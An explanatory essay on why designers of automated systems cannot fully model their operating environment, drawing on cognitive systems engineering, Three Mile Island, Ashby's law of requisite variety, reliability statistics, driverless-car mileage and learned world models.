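# The ecology problem in automation: why designers cannot fully model the world their systems work in

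## What the argument says and where it came from

Cognitive systems engineering is the study of people and machines that do mental work together, such as monitoring, diagnosing and planning. It developed around nuclear control rooms, and researchers have since applied it to cockpits and operating theatres. One of its oldest claims is that designers cannot give an automated system a complete model of the world it will work in, so the system will eventually meet conditions its design does not account for. Researchers in the field hold that experienced people are best placed to cope when that happens.

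Suppose a chemical plant is starting up after three weeks of maintenance, during which a crew replaced a pump with a slightly larger one. It is January, so the feed tank is colder than usual. Flow into the reactor vessel rises quickly and the temperature lags behind. The control software has a rule that treats this pattern as a heater failure and opens the steam valve wider. The operator on shift knows about the pump and the weather, sees that the heater is working, and holds the steam back until the temperature catches up.

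The plant controller is an *operator*, a person who works with or supervises the system in use. The odd start-up is an *anomaly*, an event or condition that departs from what the system or its procedures were designed for. The software's rule about heaters is part of the *designer's model*, the assumptions about its environment that an automated system runs on, whether engineers wrote them in or the system learned them from data. The operator and the software form a *joint cognitive system*, judged as a whole by whether the plant starts safely.

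The pump, the cold and the fact that somebody told the operator about the swap are all part of the plant's *ecology*, which is everything in the real setting that affects whether the system's actions work. The word comes from psychology. Kirlik, in *Cognitive Engineering* (2006), traces its use in this field to Egon Brunswik and James Gibson, who both studied a creature and its surroundings as one unit. Brunswik separated the cues a person can observe directly from the distant facts those cues stand for. The link between them is often only probable, which limits how accurate anyone can be. Gibson described surroundings by what they offer a particular animal for action, an idea that later fed into a method of display design called ecological interface design. Both views define an environment in relation to whoever acts in it. For example, a technician can use a hand valve on the plant floor,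 but software without an actuator cannot. The ecology problem is therefore that a designer's model may get the chemistry right and still miss much of the ecology.

### Before and after Three Mile Island

The argument is older than the field's name. Jens Rasmussen, who worked at the Danish national laboratory Risø, argued in *Man-machine communication in the light of accident record* (1969) that the designer of an industrial control system "cannot possibly foresee" every condition that will matter, and must sometimes rely on an intelligent operator to work out what is wrong and correct it. His evidence included 29 serious accidents reported in the journal *Nuclear Safety* between 1959 and 1965: fifteen at reactors, nine at chemical plants treating radioactive or fissile material, and five in hot cells, the shielded enclosures for handling such material. Most began during non-routine work such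 as first operation, experiments or maintenance. Only about five began during settled routine, and all of those started with technical failures. Rasmussen judged that in nearly every case the operators could have chosen and carried out the right action if they had known what state the plant was in.

He warned that so few cases allow only general and rather subjective conclusions. In the same review, wrong actions by people started roughly three quarters of the accidents. Rasmussen called the human element "the imp of the system" because human inventiveness makes the effects of an error impossible to predict (quoted in *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations*, Technology's Stories). Risø's researchers analysed far more than these 29 cases in those years, including more than 645 reports of human error from nuclear power and aviation (Vicente, 2001, *Cognitive engineering research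 at Risø from 1962–1979*).

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, opened as it should have but then stuck open, and the reactor lost cooling water for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. In Brunswik's terms, the operators had a cue that normally went with a shut valve, but that morning the valve was open. The *Report Of The President's Commission* found that over 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments ran off their scales. Regulators had given most of their attention to large pipe breaks and little to leaks of this size.

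The accident fits the argument well up to this point, but less well afterward, because the automatic response was right and operators with a mistaken picture of the plant overrode it. The emergency cooling pumps came on automatically, and the operators cut their flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 because they had learned to worry about filling the system completely with water. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that if they had left the pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open. The commission still refused to treat "operator error" as the fundamental cause. It pointed to poor training, confusing procedures, and a memorandum written 13 months earlier, in which an engineer at the reactor's supplier had warned of the same mistake after a similar incident elsewhere. No new instructions followed the warning.

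In *Anomaly Response*, David Woods and Erik Hollnagel describe the accident as a "fundamental surprise" that set off international efforts to re-examine how teams of operators handle plant emergencies. They named the approach in a 1983 paper, which a journal later reprinted as *Cognitive systems engineering* (Hollnagel and Woods, 1999). They proposed treating a human-machine system as a cognitive system that adapts and uses knowledge about itself and its environment to plan and change its actions, and they objected to taking it apart as if it were a mechanism. Operators have a mental model of the machine, and the machine contains an image of its operator, which the designer has to match to real people.

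Baxter, in *Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2011), counts a person using a tool, or a group of two or more people, as a joint cognitive system. A person alone is a cognitive system but not a joint one. Sanderson, in *Understanding Cognitive Work* (2017), adds that agents, the artefacts they use and the external world depend on one another so closely that researchers cannot study each alone and then add up the results.

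### Woods's computer consultant

Woods's *Cognitive Technologies* (1985) applied this way of thinking to the artificial intelligence of the day. Companies were then building expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement. Woods, who worked at Westinghouse's research centre, described a hypothetical "computer consultant" and left readers to judge how closely real products resembled it. The user starts a session, and the program selects the data it needs and requests them. It then offers a solution, which may be a list of possible diagnoses with their likelihoods. The user can ask for an explanation before accepting or overriding the solution.

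The designers of such a system concentrate on making a program that is usually right. The program cannot gather data or carry out decisions by itself, so the user does both and also filters out bad answers. In Woods's analysis, the user becomes an interface between the machine and its environment. Woods found a suggestion in the medical literature that a program should let physicians enter facts they considered important, even if it made no use of them, so that they would accept the system. This arrangement is close to the worst possible one for the ecology problem, because physicians enter facts that the model lacks without any effect on the program's answers.

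Woods's best-known objection is that users are responsible for the outcome but have only nominal authority to override the machine. In practice, they can only accept or reject its answer. Woods expected people either to always reject the machine and find reasons to call it unreliable, or to never override it because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. He called this the responsibility-authority double bind. Human specialists mostly avoid it. For example, a doctor who refers a patient usually hands over the authority and the responsibility together.

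*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes the bind operators face when their decisions are reviewed after an accident. They can be judged wrong for ignoring a machine's advice that proved correct, for following advice that proved bad, or for rightly distrusting the advice but then failing to solve the problem themselves. Written rules can create the same bind. The book recounts Larry Hirschhorn's 1993 study of a nuclear plant where, in the regulatory climate after Three Mile Island, managers demanded word-for-word compliance with procedures that were incomplete and sometimes contradicted one another. Staff coped through a covert system of working, which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

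In 1985 very little was known about how well people filter a machine's answers, and Woods could offer only a way to frame the question, borrowed from signal detection theory. Performance depends on how well the person tells right answers from wrong ones, and on how much evidence the person demands before rejecting one. Some invented figures show why both matter. Suppose a machine is right in 950 cases out of 1,000. An operator catches 40 per cent of its wrong answers, wrongly rejects 5 per cent of its right ones, and after any rejection finds the correct answer 70 per cent of the time. The operator then repairs 14 of the machine's 50 errors and spoils about 14 of its correct answers, for no net gain. With a machine that is right only 800 times, the same operator repairs 56 errors and spoils 12 correct answers. The more accurate the machine, the better its supervisor has to be at telling right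 answers from wrong ones to improve on it. Woods thought that the machine and its user together were unlikely to do better than the machine alone, and might do worse.

Woods blamed the arrangement for this. One engineer he quotes described software for laying out integrated circuits that was designed to do the whole job itself. It left five wires unconnected, and the designer who had to finish the job didn't know why the rest was laid out as it was and had to rethink the problem from the beginning. Woods wanted machines that help while the person is still working the problem out. Studies of advice sessions at a university computing service supported him. Sessions went badly when the adviser asked for some facts, thought, and announced a solution, often to a problem slightly different from the user's. They went better when the adviser and user shared control and each knew part of what mattered.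 A machine could act as this kind of adviser by criticising the user's plan, warning of side effects, or displaying the state of the work so that the user could reason about it. Woods accepted that automating the decision is reasonable where the difficulty is a dangerous environment.

### The argument step by step

The parts of the argument come from several authors over several decades. Put together, they run as follows.

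1. The designer's model leaves things out.
2. The environment keeps changing, partly because of the system itself.
3. The system cannot reliably tell when its model has stopped fitting.
4. Experienced operators have information and knowledge that the model lacks.

*Conclusion:* experienced operators are best placed to handle anomalies.

Hollnagel still defends the first two premises. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, distinguish work as designers imagine it from work as people do it, and maintain that the two will always differ because working conditions are never stable or fully predictable. New equipment can widen the difference. The paper cites a study of heart operations in which a new patient monitor required the anaesthetic team to go through an elaborate set-up routine before every case to get what the staff came to call the "normal" screen.

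Hollnagel and Dekker also give a formal description of a machine that helps with the third premise. A finite automaton has a set of inputs *I*, a set of outputs *O* and a set of internal states *S*. One rule, λ: *S* × *I* → *S*, fixes the next state, and another, δ: *S* × *I* → *O*, fixes the next output. If an input lies outside *I*, the rules are undefined and the machine does nothing or falls back on a default. If the machine misidentifies an input, it may end up in a state nobody anticipated. Hollnagel and Dekker have a user's commands in mind, but the same description applies to the plant's flow and temperature readings. Those readings were valid inputs, and nothing in the rules marked them as coming from a plant with a different pump.

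On the fourth premise, Woods and Hollnagel, in *Discovering Patterns in Joint Cognitive Systems at Work*, recall a training simulator in the year after Three Mile Island. One operator kept walking over to the reactor displays during simulated faults, and the observers could not tell how he knew to look there. When the observers asked, the operators gave only vague answers. It is hard for designers to model knowledge that operators cannot put into words.

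Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if operators still have the skill, time and means to act. Defenders of the argument often leave this fifth premise unstated. Skill fades without practice, one of the "ironies of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Some faults develop faster than anyone can think, so operators may run out of time. The double bind takes away the means to act, as does a control panel like the one at Three Mile Island.

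The conclusion also has two readings. The weak claim is that some anomalies will need people. Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987) argue for a version of it in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*. They say that because designers cannot foresee the right response to every disturbance, they need a "representative on site" to complete the design as events require. They accept that where reaction times are very short or the consequences very serious, the designer should analyse the event in advance and let an automatic system respond. The strong claim is that people will always handle anomalies better than machines. One clear counterexample would refute this, and the emergency pumps at Three Mile Island come close to being one. The strong claim also fits badly with the field's own unit of study, because it compares people with machines, whereas Hollnagel and Woods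 asked how well the two perform together.

The weak claim is much easier to defend, but it doesn't establish how many anomalies will need people, or which ones. A plant manager would need to know both to decide whether to keep three operators on the night shift or one.

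## Why a designer's model of the environment is incomplete

Few engineers would call any model of a system's environment complete. It is more useful to ask whether enough effort could close the gap between the model and the world, and how large the gap still is after years of careful work. Logic and control theory are relevant to the first question. Answering the second requires counting the surprises that turn up in use. The size of the gap matters in practice because it partly determines, for example, how many operators a plant needs on a night shift.

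### Listing the conditions

The chemical plant's rule for spotting a heater failure is sound as long as the pump is the same size as before, the feed tank is at its usual temperature and the thermometer works. An engineer could write those conditions into the rule. A colleague could then point out that somebody might have left a bypass valve open, and the rule would need another condition.

However many conditions a programmer lists for an action to succeed, somebody can think of another. The computer scientist McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, called this the qualification problem. His example is crossing a river in a rowboat, which works only if the oars and rowlocks are present and unbroken and fit each other. He also imagined giving a dunce the old puzzle about getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a boat that holds two. The dunce proposes using a bridge, since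 the puzzle doesn't rule one out, and then a helicopter. When he hears the official solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

McCarthy's way round the problem was to let a program assume that nothing is wrong unless its facts imply that something is. Let *A* be everything the program has been told, and let *P* be a property such as "prevents the boat from being used". Circumscribing *P* means adding this rule for any candidate property Φ:

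[*A*(Φ) ∧ ∀*x* (Φ(*x*) → *P*(*x*))] → ∀*x* (*P*(*x*) → Φ(*x*))

If Φ fits everything in *A* and applies only to things that have *P*, then it applies to all the things that have *P*. In effect, the program accepts only the obstacles that the facts force it to accept. If a leak is later added to the facts, the program withdraws its conclusion that the boat is usable. This is impossible in ordinary logic, where an extra fact can never cancel a conclusion.

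This makes the incompleteness manageable but does not remove it. In a puzzle, everyone accepts that nothing unmentioned exists, but McCarthy wrote that on a real river bank the same reasoning gives only a hypothesis, which is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. He also doubted that probabilities would help, because people think of the normal case first and usually don't consider bridges or sea monsters as possibilities that need a probability.

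McCarthy thought that successful people have to jump to conclusions in the same way. The plant operator therefore faces the qualification problem too, but did better than the software because somebody had mentioned the pump.

Faults can also occur together, which adds to the possibilities a designer must consider. Hollnagel and Lind (1982), in *Self-Reference as a Problem in the Control of Complex Systems*, estimated that a typical power plant has several hundred valves, pumps and tanks, and considered it impossible to predict every way such a plant could malfunction. With 300 components, there are 44,850 possible pairs of simultaneous faults and about 4.5 million sets of three. Most of these would be harmless or would call for the same response as a single fault, so the totals exaggerate the difficulty, but someone would still have to work through them to find the ones that matter.

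Designers also simplify without noticing. *Keeping it too simple* (Feltovich, Hoffman and colleagues, 2004) calls this the reductive tendency. Anyone learning a complicated subject, including a designer, has an incomplete and somewhat simplified understanding of it. Designers face the same difficulties in designing a system as its users face in the work it is meant to support. A typical mistake is to assume that a feature that works well in one workplace will have the same effect in others.

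Two incidents show that the facts missing from a designer's model can be ordinary. *Model error* (2025), a software engineer's blog post, retells press reports of how a journalist ended up in a private group chat of senior American officials. A spokesman had pasted the journalist's email, including the phone number in its signature, into a text message. The recipient's phone suggested adding that number to the spokesman's contact entry, because its software treated a number in a message as the sender's. In the other incident, a lorry was slowly reversing towards a driverless shuttle. According to Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, the lorry driver expected the shuttle to back up, as a human driver would have done. The shuttle could not reverse, and the lorry driver did not know that nobody was driving it. Even perfect sensors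 could have missed the lorry driver's expectation.

### Disturbances and responses

Even a designer with a full list of disturbances would have to give the controller enough different responses to deal with them. Ashby (1956) worked out how many in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. He described a game in which one player picks a row of a table, and the other sees the choice and then picks a column. The letter where the row and column cross is the outcome. In a control problem, the rows are disturbances, the columns are the controller's responses, and the table is the way the world works. The first three rows below come from Ashby, and the other three extend his example.

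| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |
| 4 | e | d | f |
| 5 | d | f | e |
| 6 | f | e | d |

Suppose *a* means the reactor is at the right temperature. For disturbances 1 to 3, the controller can always produce *a* by responding with β, α and γ respectively. For disturbances 4 to 6, it can never produce *a*, and the best it can do is hold the outcome at *d*. With only three responses to six disturbances, the controller cannot reduce the number of outcomes below two.

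Ashby proved this for any table in which no column contains the same outcome twice. With *r* rows and *c* columns, the controller cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below *r*/*c*. To keep the outcome the same from one row to the next, it has to move to a column it has not yet used, and after *c* rows it has used them all. If *V* stands for the logarithm of the number of possibilities, then

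*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses)

In the table, this is log₂ 6 − log₂ 3 = 1 bit, or two outcomes. Ashby called the result the law of requisite variety.

He also proved a version for disturbances that arrive continually and with unequal frequency. It uses entropy, *H*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Let *D* be the disturbance, *R* the response and *E* the outcome, and write *H*_D(*R*) for the uncertainty that remains about the response once the disturbance is known. The joint uncertainty of *D* and *R* can be split in two ways:

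*H*(*D*) + *H*_D(*R*) = *H*(*R*) + *H*_R(*D*)

The condition about repeats becomes *H*_R(*E*) ≥ *H*_R(*D*), meaning that under a fixed response the outcome varies at least as much as the disturbance. Substituting this gives *H*(*D*) + *H*_D(*R*) ≤ *H*(*R*) + *H*_R(*E*). The right-hand side is the joint uncertainty of *R* and *E*, which can't exceed *H*(*R*) + *H*(*E*). It follows that

*H*(*E*) ≥ *H*(*D*) + *H*_D(*R*) − *H*(*R*)

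If the six disturbances are equally likely and the controller responds as described, *H*(*D*) is 2.58 bits, *H*(*R*) is 1.58 bits and *H*_D(*R*) is zero, so at least one bit of uncertainty remains in the outcome. If the controller picks its responses at random, *H*_D(*R*) equals *H*(*R*), the two terms cancel, and the responses don't reduce the uncertainty. A controller must therefore distinguish disturbances as well as respond to them. The plant software could hold the steam back, but it couldn't distinguish a larger pump from a failed heater.

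Ashby's law is a mathematical result about tables of disturbances, responses and outcomes. As Ashby pointed out, it does not depend on experiment, so it cannot show what any real environment is like. If an outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, the minimum variety of outcomes falls by a further log *k*. In many settings *k* is large because many disturbances need no special response. A tortoise's shell, for example, protects it from many kinds of blows and bites without the tortoise having to tell them apart. The law also applies to people, so an operator with three valves is as limited as software with three valves. The designer's model is an attempt to write the table down, and the law offers no way to find disturbances the designer has left out.

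### The good regulator theorem

People often cite *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) as proof that control requires a model. Conant and Ashby considered a regulator whose actions *R*, together with events *S* in the rest of the system, determine an outcome *Z*. They took the probabilities of the events in *S* as given and defined the best regulators as those that make the entropy of *Z* as small as possible. They proved that the simplest of these follows a mapping *h*: *S* → *R*, which means that it always does the same thing in the same situation.

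To prove this, suppose that in one situation a regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome *z*₁ and sometimes another that leads to *z*₂. Shifting some probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall makes the outcomes less evenly spread, which lowers their entropy, so the regulator was not the best possible. A best regulator can therefore use several actions in one situation only if they all lead to the same outcome. All but one of those actions can be removed without changing the outcomes, which leaves a mapping from situations to actions.

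In Ashby's game, the instruction "β for 1, α for 2, γ for 3" is such a mapping. Conant and Ashby would count it as a model of the disturbances, although it has only three entries and includes no chemistry. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth objects that a regulator that merely copied its input would also count as a model. He adds that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system's state. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some equally successful regulators are not models even in their sense, though they considered those regulators unnecessarily complicated.

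Readers have often taken more from the title than the proof supports. *Model error*, for example, cites it for the claim that every control system must contain a model of the system it controls. Wentworth shows that a regulator needs an internal model under narrower conditions. Information has to arrive before the task it will be used for is known, there has to be a reason to store as little of it as possible, and the later tasks have to be varied enough that almost any difference in the system's state could matter. A plant operator reading the log at the start of a shift is in roughly that position, because they don't yet know which fault will occur that night.

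In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) repaired the theorem in another way. They count an agent as a good regulator if, from some starting conditions, it and its environment stay within acceptable states forever. An observer can always describe such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it receives signals. But these beliefs are part of the observer's description, and they may be trivial. This accounts for simple robots and simulated creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model.

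The theorem doesn't support the claim that good control requires a full model, so it can't be used to argue that automation must fail because no full model exists. It also assumes that the possible situations and their frequencies are known, and a designer lacks this knowledge.

### How much can trouble-free running prove?

A designer who can't list every condition can still run the system and see how often it fails. Suppose a system fails with an unknown probability *p* on each trial, and it has completed *n* independent trials without a failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that keeps this chance at 5 per cent or more satisfies

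(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. After 1,000 start-ups without trouble, the plant's managers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 will go wrong, but they can't conclude that none will.

In civil aviation, a common target for catastrophic failures is one per billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing this through operation alone takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 342,000 years for one machine and 34 years for 10,000 machines running in parallel. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli also concluded that testing for such low failure rates is impractical. They rejected the popular shortcut of having several teams write the program separately and multiplying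 the probabilities that each version fails. Multiplying is valid only if the versions fail independently, and showing that at such low rates would take just as much testing.

Mathematical proof can replace testing for some questions because it can show that software meets its specification for every input the specification covers. But the specification is part of the designer's model. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, note that even strong guarantees of this kind rest on assumptions that are hard to validate. A machine learning system may have no explicit specification to check against, because its designers express the desired behaviour only through their choice of training data and objective.

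Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher. One hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

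Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has probably covered that distance by now. It reported 96 million miles with nobody at the wheel up to June 2025, and 127 million up to September. At that pace of 31 million miles a quarter, it would reach 275 million by about December 2026 even without further growth, and the service has kept expanding.

Driving the required distance doesn't complete Kalra and Paddock's test, which also requires that nobody has died. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person was killed. Nobody blames the Waymo, but the death counts because the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles also includes deaths regardless of blame. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Waymo has also changed its software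 many times, so the miles do not all test the same system. And the test measures how often people die, which is only loosely related to how often a car meets something its model leaves out, because many such encounters end with only a car stopped in an awkward place.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Designers can estimate how much is missing from a list without knowing what the missing items are. Alan Turing devised the method during his wartime codebreaking work, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose the operators of a fleet have recorded 10,000 unusual events and sorted them into kinds, and 600 of those kinds have occurred only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is 600/10,000, or 6 per cent.

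To see why, we can remove each event from the record in turn and check whether another of the same kind remains. For 600 of the 10,000 events, none does, so the removed event would have been new 6 per cent of the time. The next event is in almost the same position as each removed one, so it has about a 6 per cent chance of being new. If the fleet meets 1,000 unusual events a year, its operators should expect slightly fewer than 60 of them to be of kinds they have never seen.

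The estimate depends on how finely people sort the events, because "animal on the road" and "moose on the road" give different counts. It doesn't measure how dangerous the new kinds of events will be. It also assumes that next year's events come from the same mix as last year's. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it meets in use, can make that assumption false. Still, the estimate gives managers a number to track instead of a vague worry about unknown events. If the share of events seen only once is falling quickly, the list of known kinds is becoming more complete.

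How quickly the failure rate falls depends on how failures are distributed among kinds. Imagine two systems that each fail once in every 1,000 hours, with engineers who permanently fix each kind of failure the first time it appears. The first system has ten kinds of failure, each occurring once in 10,000 hours. After 50,000 hours the engineers have very likely seen all ten, and the expected failure rate has dropped by more than 99 per cent. The second has 10,000 kinds, each occurring once in 10 million hours. After the same 50,000 hours the engineers have fixed about 50 of them and reduced the failure rate by half a per cent.

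Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of driverless cars, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that surprises on the road may have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very many rare kinds together make up a large share of the total. If so, fixing the common kinds brings quick progress at first, but each later fix removes only a tiny part of what remains.

Real distributions are likely to mix common and rare kinds of surprise. A simple example has one million kinds, where the second most common occurs half as often as the most common, the third occurs a third as often, and so on. Engineers again fix each kind perfectly the first time it appears. The table measures the amount of testing by how many times the most common kind would have appeared if nobody had fixed it.

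| Length of testing | Share of the original surprise rate remaining |
|---|---|
| 10 appearances | 76% |
| 100 appearances | 60% |
| 1,000 appearances | 44% |
| 10,000 appearances | 28% |

Total testing must grow tenfold for each further 16 percentage points. These numbers come from an invented distribution and are not a forecast for cars, but they do show that a steady stream of repairs is weak evidence that a system is nearly finished.

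Cummings raised the same doubt about computer vision in 2021. When a car failed to recognise a road sign partly hidden by a branch, engineers typically proposed collecting more pictures of such signs. Cummings questioned how long they could keep doing this, since each new sensor and condition required more data. Her examples describe the systems of that time, and Waymo's mileage since then suggests that more data and better methods worked better than she expected, at least in the cities where its cars drive.

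### What careful engineering leaves behind

Spacecraft are a useful test because engineers spend years trying to foresee what could go wrong with them. In *Extreme Problem Solving*, McTigue, Parisi and colleagues counted 362 anomalies across the 11 crewed Apollo missions, or about 33 per flight. On the International Space Station, they counted 67 high-priority anomalies from 2002 to 2019, including 18 incidents in the station's own subsystems that needed urgent diagnosis. They conclude that engineers cannot anticipate or design out every potential problem.

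The two totals aren't comparable, since the Apollo figure includes anomalies of every priority. Neither shows how many of the events were unforeseen. NASA records an anomaly even when a part breaks in a way its designers expected and the crew has a written procedure for it. The counts are therefore better treated as an upper limit on how often the designers' models fell short.

Even so, they answer part of the plant manager's question. Eighteen urgent diagnoses in 18 years is about one a year, and if the underlying rate was steady, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.6 to 1.6 a year. Planners can use such a figure to decide how much expert help to keep available without knowing what the next fault will be, but they can't use it to work out which experts they will need.

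### When an incomplete model is good enough

Every model leaves things out, and many still work. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues that when an AI system learns to predict its surroundings, its model needs to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose. On this view, a gap in a plant controller's model is not alarming in itself, just as a road map doesn't need to show individual trees.

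Automated metros are the best example in support of the objection. Line 14 of the Paris metro has run without drivers since it opened in 1998. The trains have their own tunnel, and doors along the platform edge keep passengers off the track, so the trains avoid most of what makes city driving hard. The designers simplified the environment enough that a modest model was enough to deal with it. In Ashby's terms, the tunnel and doors act like the tortoise's shell, blocking disturbances so that the controller doesn't have to tell them apart.

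A controller can also be simple where the same few responses work against many disturbances. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an encyclopaedia entry on cybernetics, gives the example of a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poisons with only two actions, making its random movements more frequent or less frequent. This is usually enough, but that level of reliability suits bacteria better than chemical plants, because a bacterial population can survive losing many members.

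The objection succeeds for closed settings, and it shows that premise 1 alone doesn't imply that automation is unsafe. It is harder to apply elsewhere. Designers have to decide which properties matter before the system has met the cases that would show they chose wrongly. The plant's designers presumably thought that pump size didn't matter, and they were right until the maintenance crew changed the pump. Keeping a setting closed also takes fences, inspections and door repairs. Where designers can't close the setting, calling a model "good enough" is a claim about how often its omissions will cause harm. The rule of three gives the amount of experience needed to support that claim when the harm is severe.

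### Models that learn from broad data

A different objection is that the qualification problem mainly concerns rules that people write by hand. A system trained on a vast range of text, images or driving may have learned facts that no engineer thought to list. For example, if the training data include enough examples of objects falling off lorries, engineers don't have to write a rule about mattresses on motorways.

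There is now some theory behind this. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that can reach many different goals in an environment with a fixed set of states. A goal may consist of up to *n* steps to be completed in order, and the agent's success rate on each goal must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. They proved that anyone who can observe how such an agent chooses between goals can work out approximately how the environment behaves. If an action leads from one state to another with probability *P*, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

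√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

An agent that is good at enough long tasks must therefore have learned a model, even if nobody intended it to. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that act partly at random, though the models recovered from the latter are less accurate.

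The same formula shows that such a model may be inaccurate for rare events. Take an agent that handles goals of 201 steps with δ = 0.05. For an event with a probability of one half, the error is at most about 0.05, so the agent must have a good idea of how likely the event is. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the error can be as large as 0.0032, more than three times the probability itself. The agent could meet the theorem's conditions while treating the event as impossible. To guarantee an estimate within half of the true value, it would have to handle goals of about 8,400 steps. Richens and colleagues also conclude that an agent that is less than perfect, or that plans only a limited way ahead, may never have learned some of the rare transitions. The agent may know more than the theorem guarantees, but the guarantee is weakest for rare events, which matter most for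 the ecology problem.

Simulation can partly make up for an incomplete model, because developers can show a system more rare events in an afternoon than it would meet in years of use. They can write these events themselves or generate them with a learned simulator, one of the things researchers now call a world model. Simulation can cover rare events that developers can anticipate, and it can also combine familiar elements in ways nobody planned. It helps less with events that developers haven't anticipated and that can't be inferred from the training data. The simulator is also a model, and Kroll and Berzins point out that a finite set of data cannot cover every event in a physical environment, where the possibilities are usually unbounded.

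Broad training weakens premise 1. The fact that no engineer had listed a case used to be good evidence that the automation would mishandle it, but this is no longer true for a learned system. The gap has to be measured for each system, using counts of new kinds of event and long records of use. This is harder than it was with written rules, because an engineer can check whether a list of rules includes pump size, but nobody can read a trained network that way.

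## How the environment changes after the design is finished

A designer's model can fit its environment perfectly when it is finished and later stop fitting. According to Premise 2, the environment keeps changing, partly because of the system itself. Some changes would have happened anyway, like the cold January at the chemical plant. Others happen because people work differently once the system arrives, or because the system's outputs alter the data it later receives. Retraining is the usual remedy for all three kinds of change, but it works better for some than for others.

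### Drift

Distribution shift can mean that the mix of cases changes while each kind of case behaves as before. If the plant does more of its start-ups in winter, a model that has learned from plenty of winter start-ups needs no correction. Distribution shift can also mean that the same readings now indicate something different. After the crew fitted the larger pump, a fast flow with a lagging temperature no longer meant that the heater had failed, and more data from before the change would only have reinforced the outdated rule.

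Workplaces change over time. Naikar and Elix (2016), in *Integrated System Design*, list causes of this change both inside a workplace, such as faults and staff shortages, and outside it, such as the weather and the economy. Designers mainly need to know how quickly the change does damage.

Many hospitals use models that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from routine records. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports results for such a model, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested on patients from 2017 to 2019. Out of 100 of the later patients, about 11 would have sepsis. The model would miss one more of those 11 than it would have among the earlier patients, and raise seven more false alarms among the other 89. If the decline was steady, that is less than one extra false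 alarm per 100 patients each year, so a hospital that checked its model annually would have had time to react.

### People adapt to the system

Cognitive systems engineers have two principles about how people change workplaces. The Envisioned World Principle is that new technology changes the workplace it enters, sometimes for the worse, even when the design is good. The Moving Target Principle is that workplaces are always changing anyway, and that the mental demands of a job can change even if its subject matter doesn't. For example, the physics of the atmosphere hasn't changed in fifty years, but a forecaster's job changes with each new forecasting method. A designer therefore has to predict a workplace that won't exist until the system is in it. Sanderson quotes Woods's description of designs as "hypotheses about how artifacts shape cognition and collaboration".

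When the hypothesis fails, it is often because people use up the improvement. Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, calls this the law of stretched systems. Every system runs close to its capacity, and when new technology creates spare capacity, people use it to work faster or take on more. Woods quotes a review of the 1991 Gulf War, which found that when equipment was meant to ease the burden on operators, the military almost without exception used it to demand more of them.

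Suppose new software at the chemical plant cuts start-up time from ten hours to six. Managers may then schedule more start-ups and leave less time after maintenance. The software's success would then expose it to more cold tanks and half-finished repairs than its designers found in the old records.

Woods calls this a law, but it is a generalisation from field studies, and he gives no figures for how often it fails. It should hold best where someone benefits from extra output. A hospital that bought faster software and used the time saved to let its nurses spend longer with the same number of patients would be a counterexample.

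*Beyond Simon's Slice* (Hoffman and Woods, 2011) describes five trade-offs that limit any system in which people and intelligent machines work together. One of them, bounded ecology, is that such a system can never match its environment completely. Its managers have to choose between fitting today's conditions closely and keeping the capacity to adapt to different ones. A plant with exactly enough operators for normal running costs less than one with a spare operator on each shift, but an abnormal event can wipe out the saving. The trade-off doesn't determine how much spare capacity a manager should keep, and the law of stretched systems suggests that other people will keep finding uses for whatever is spare.

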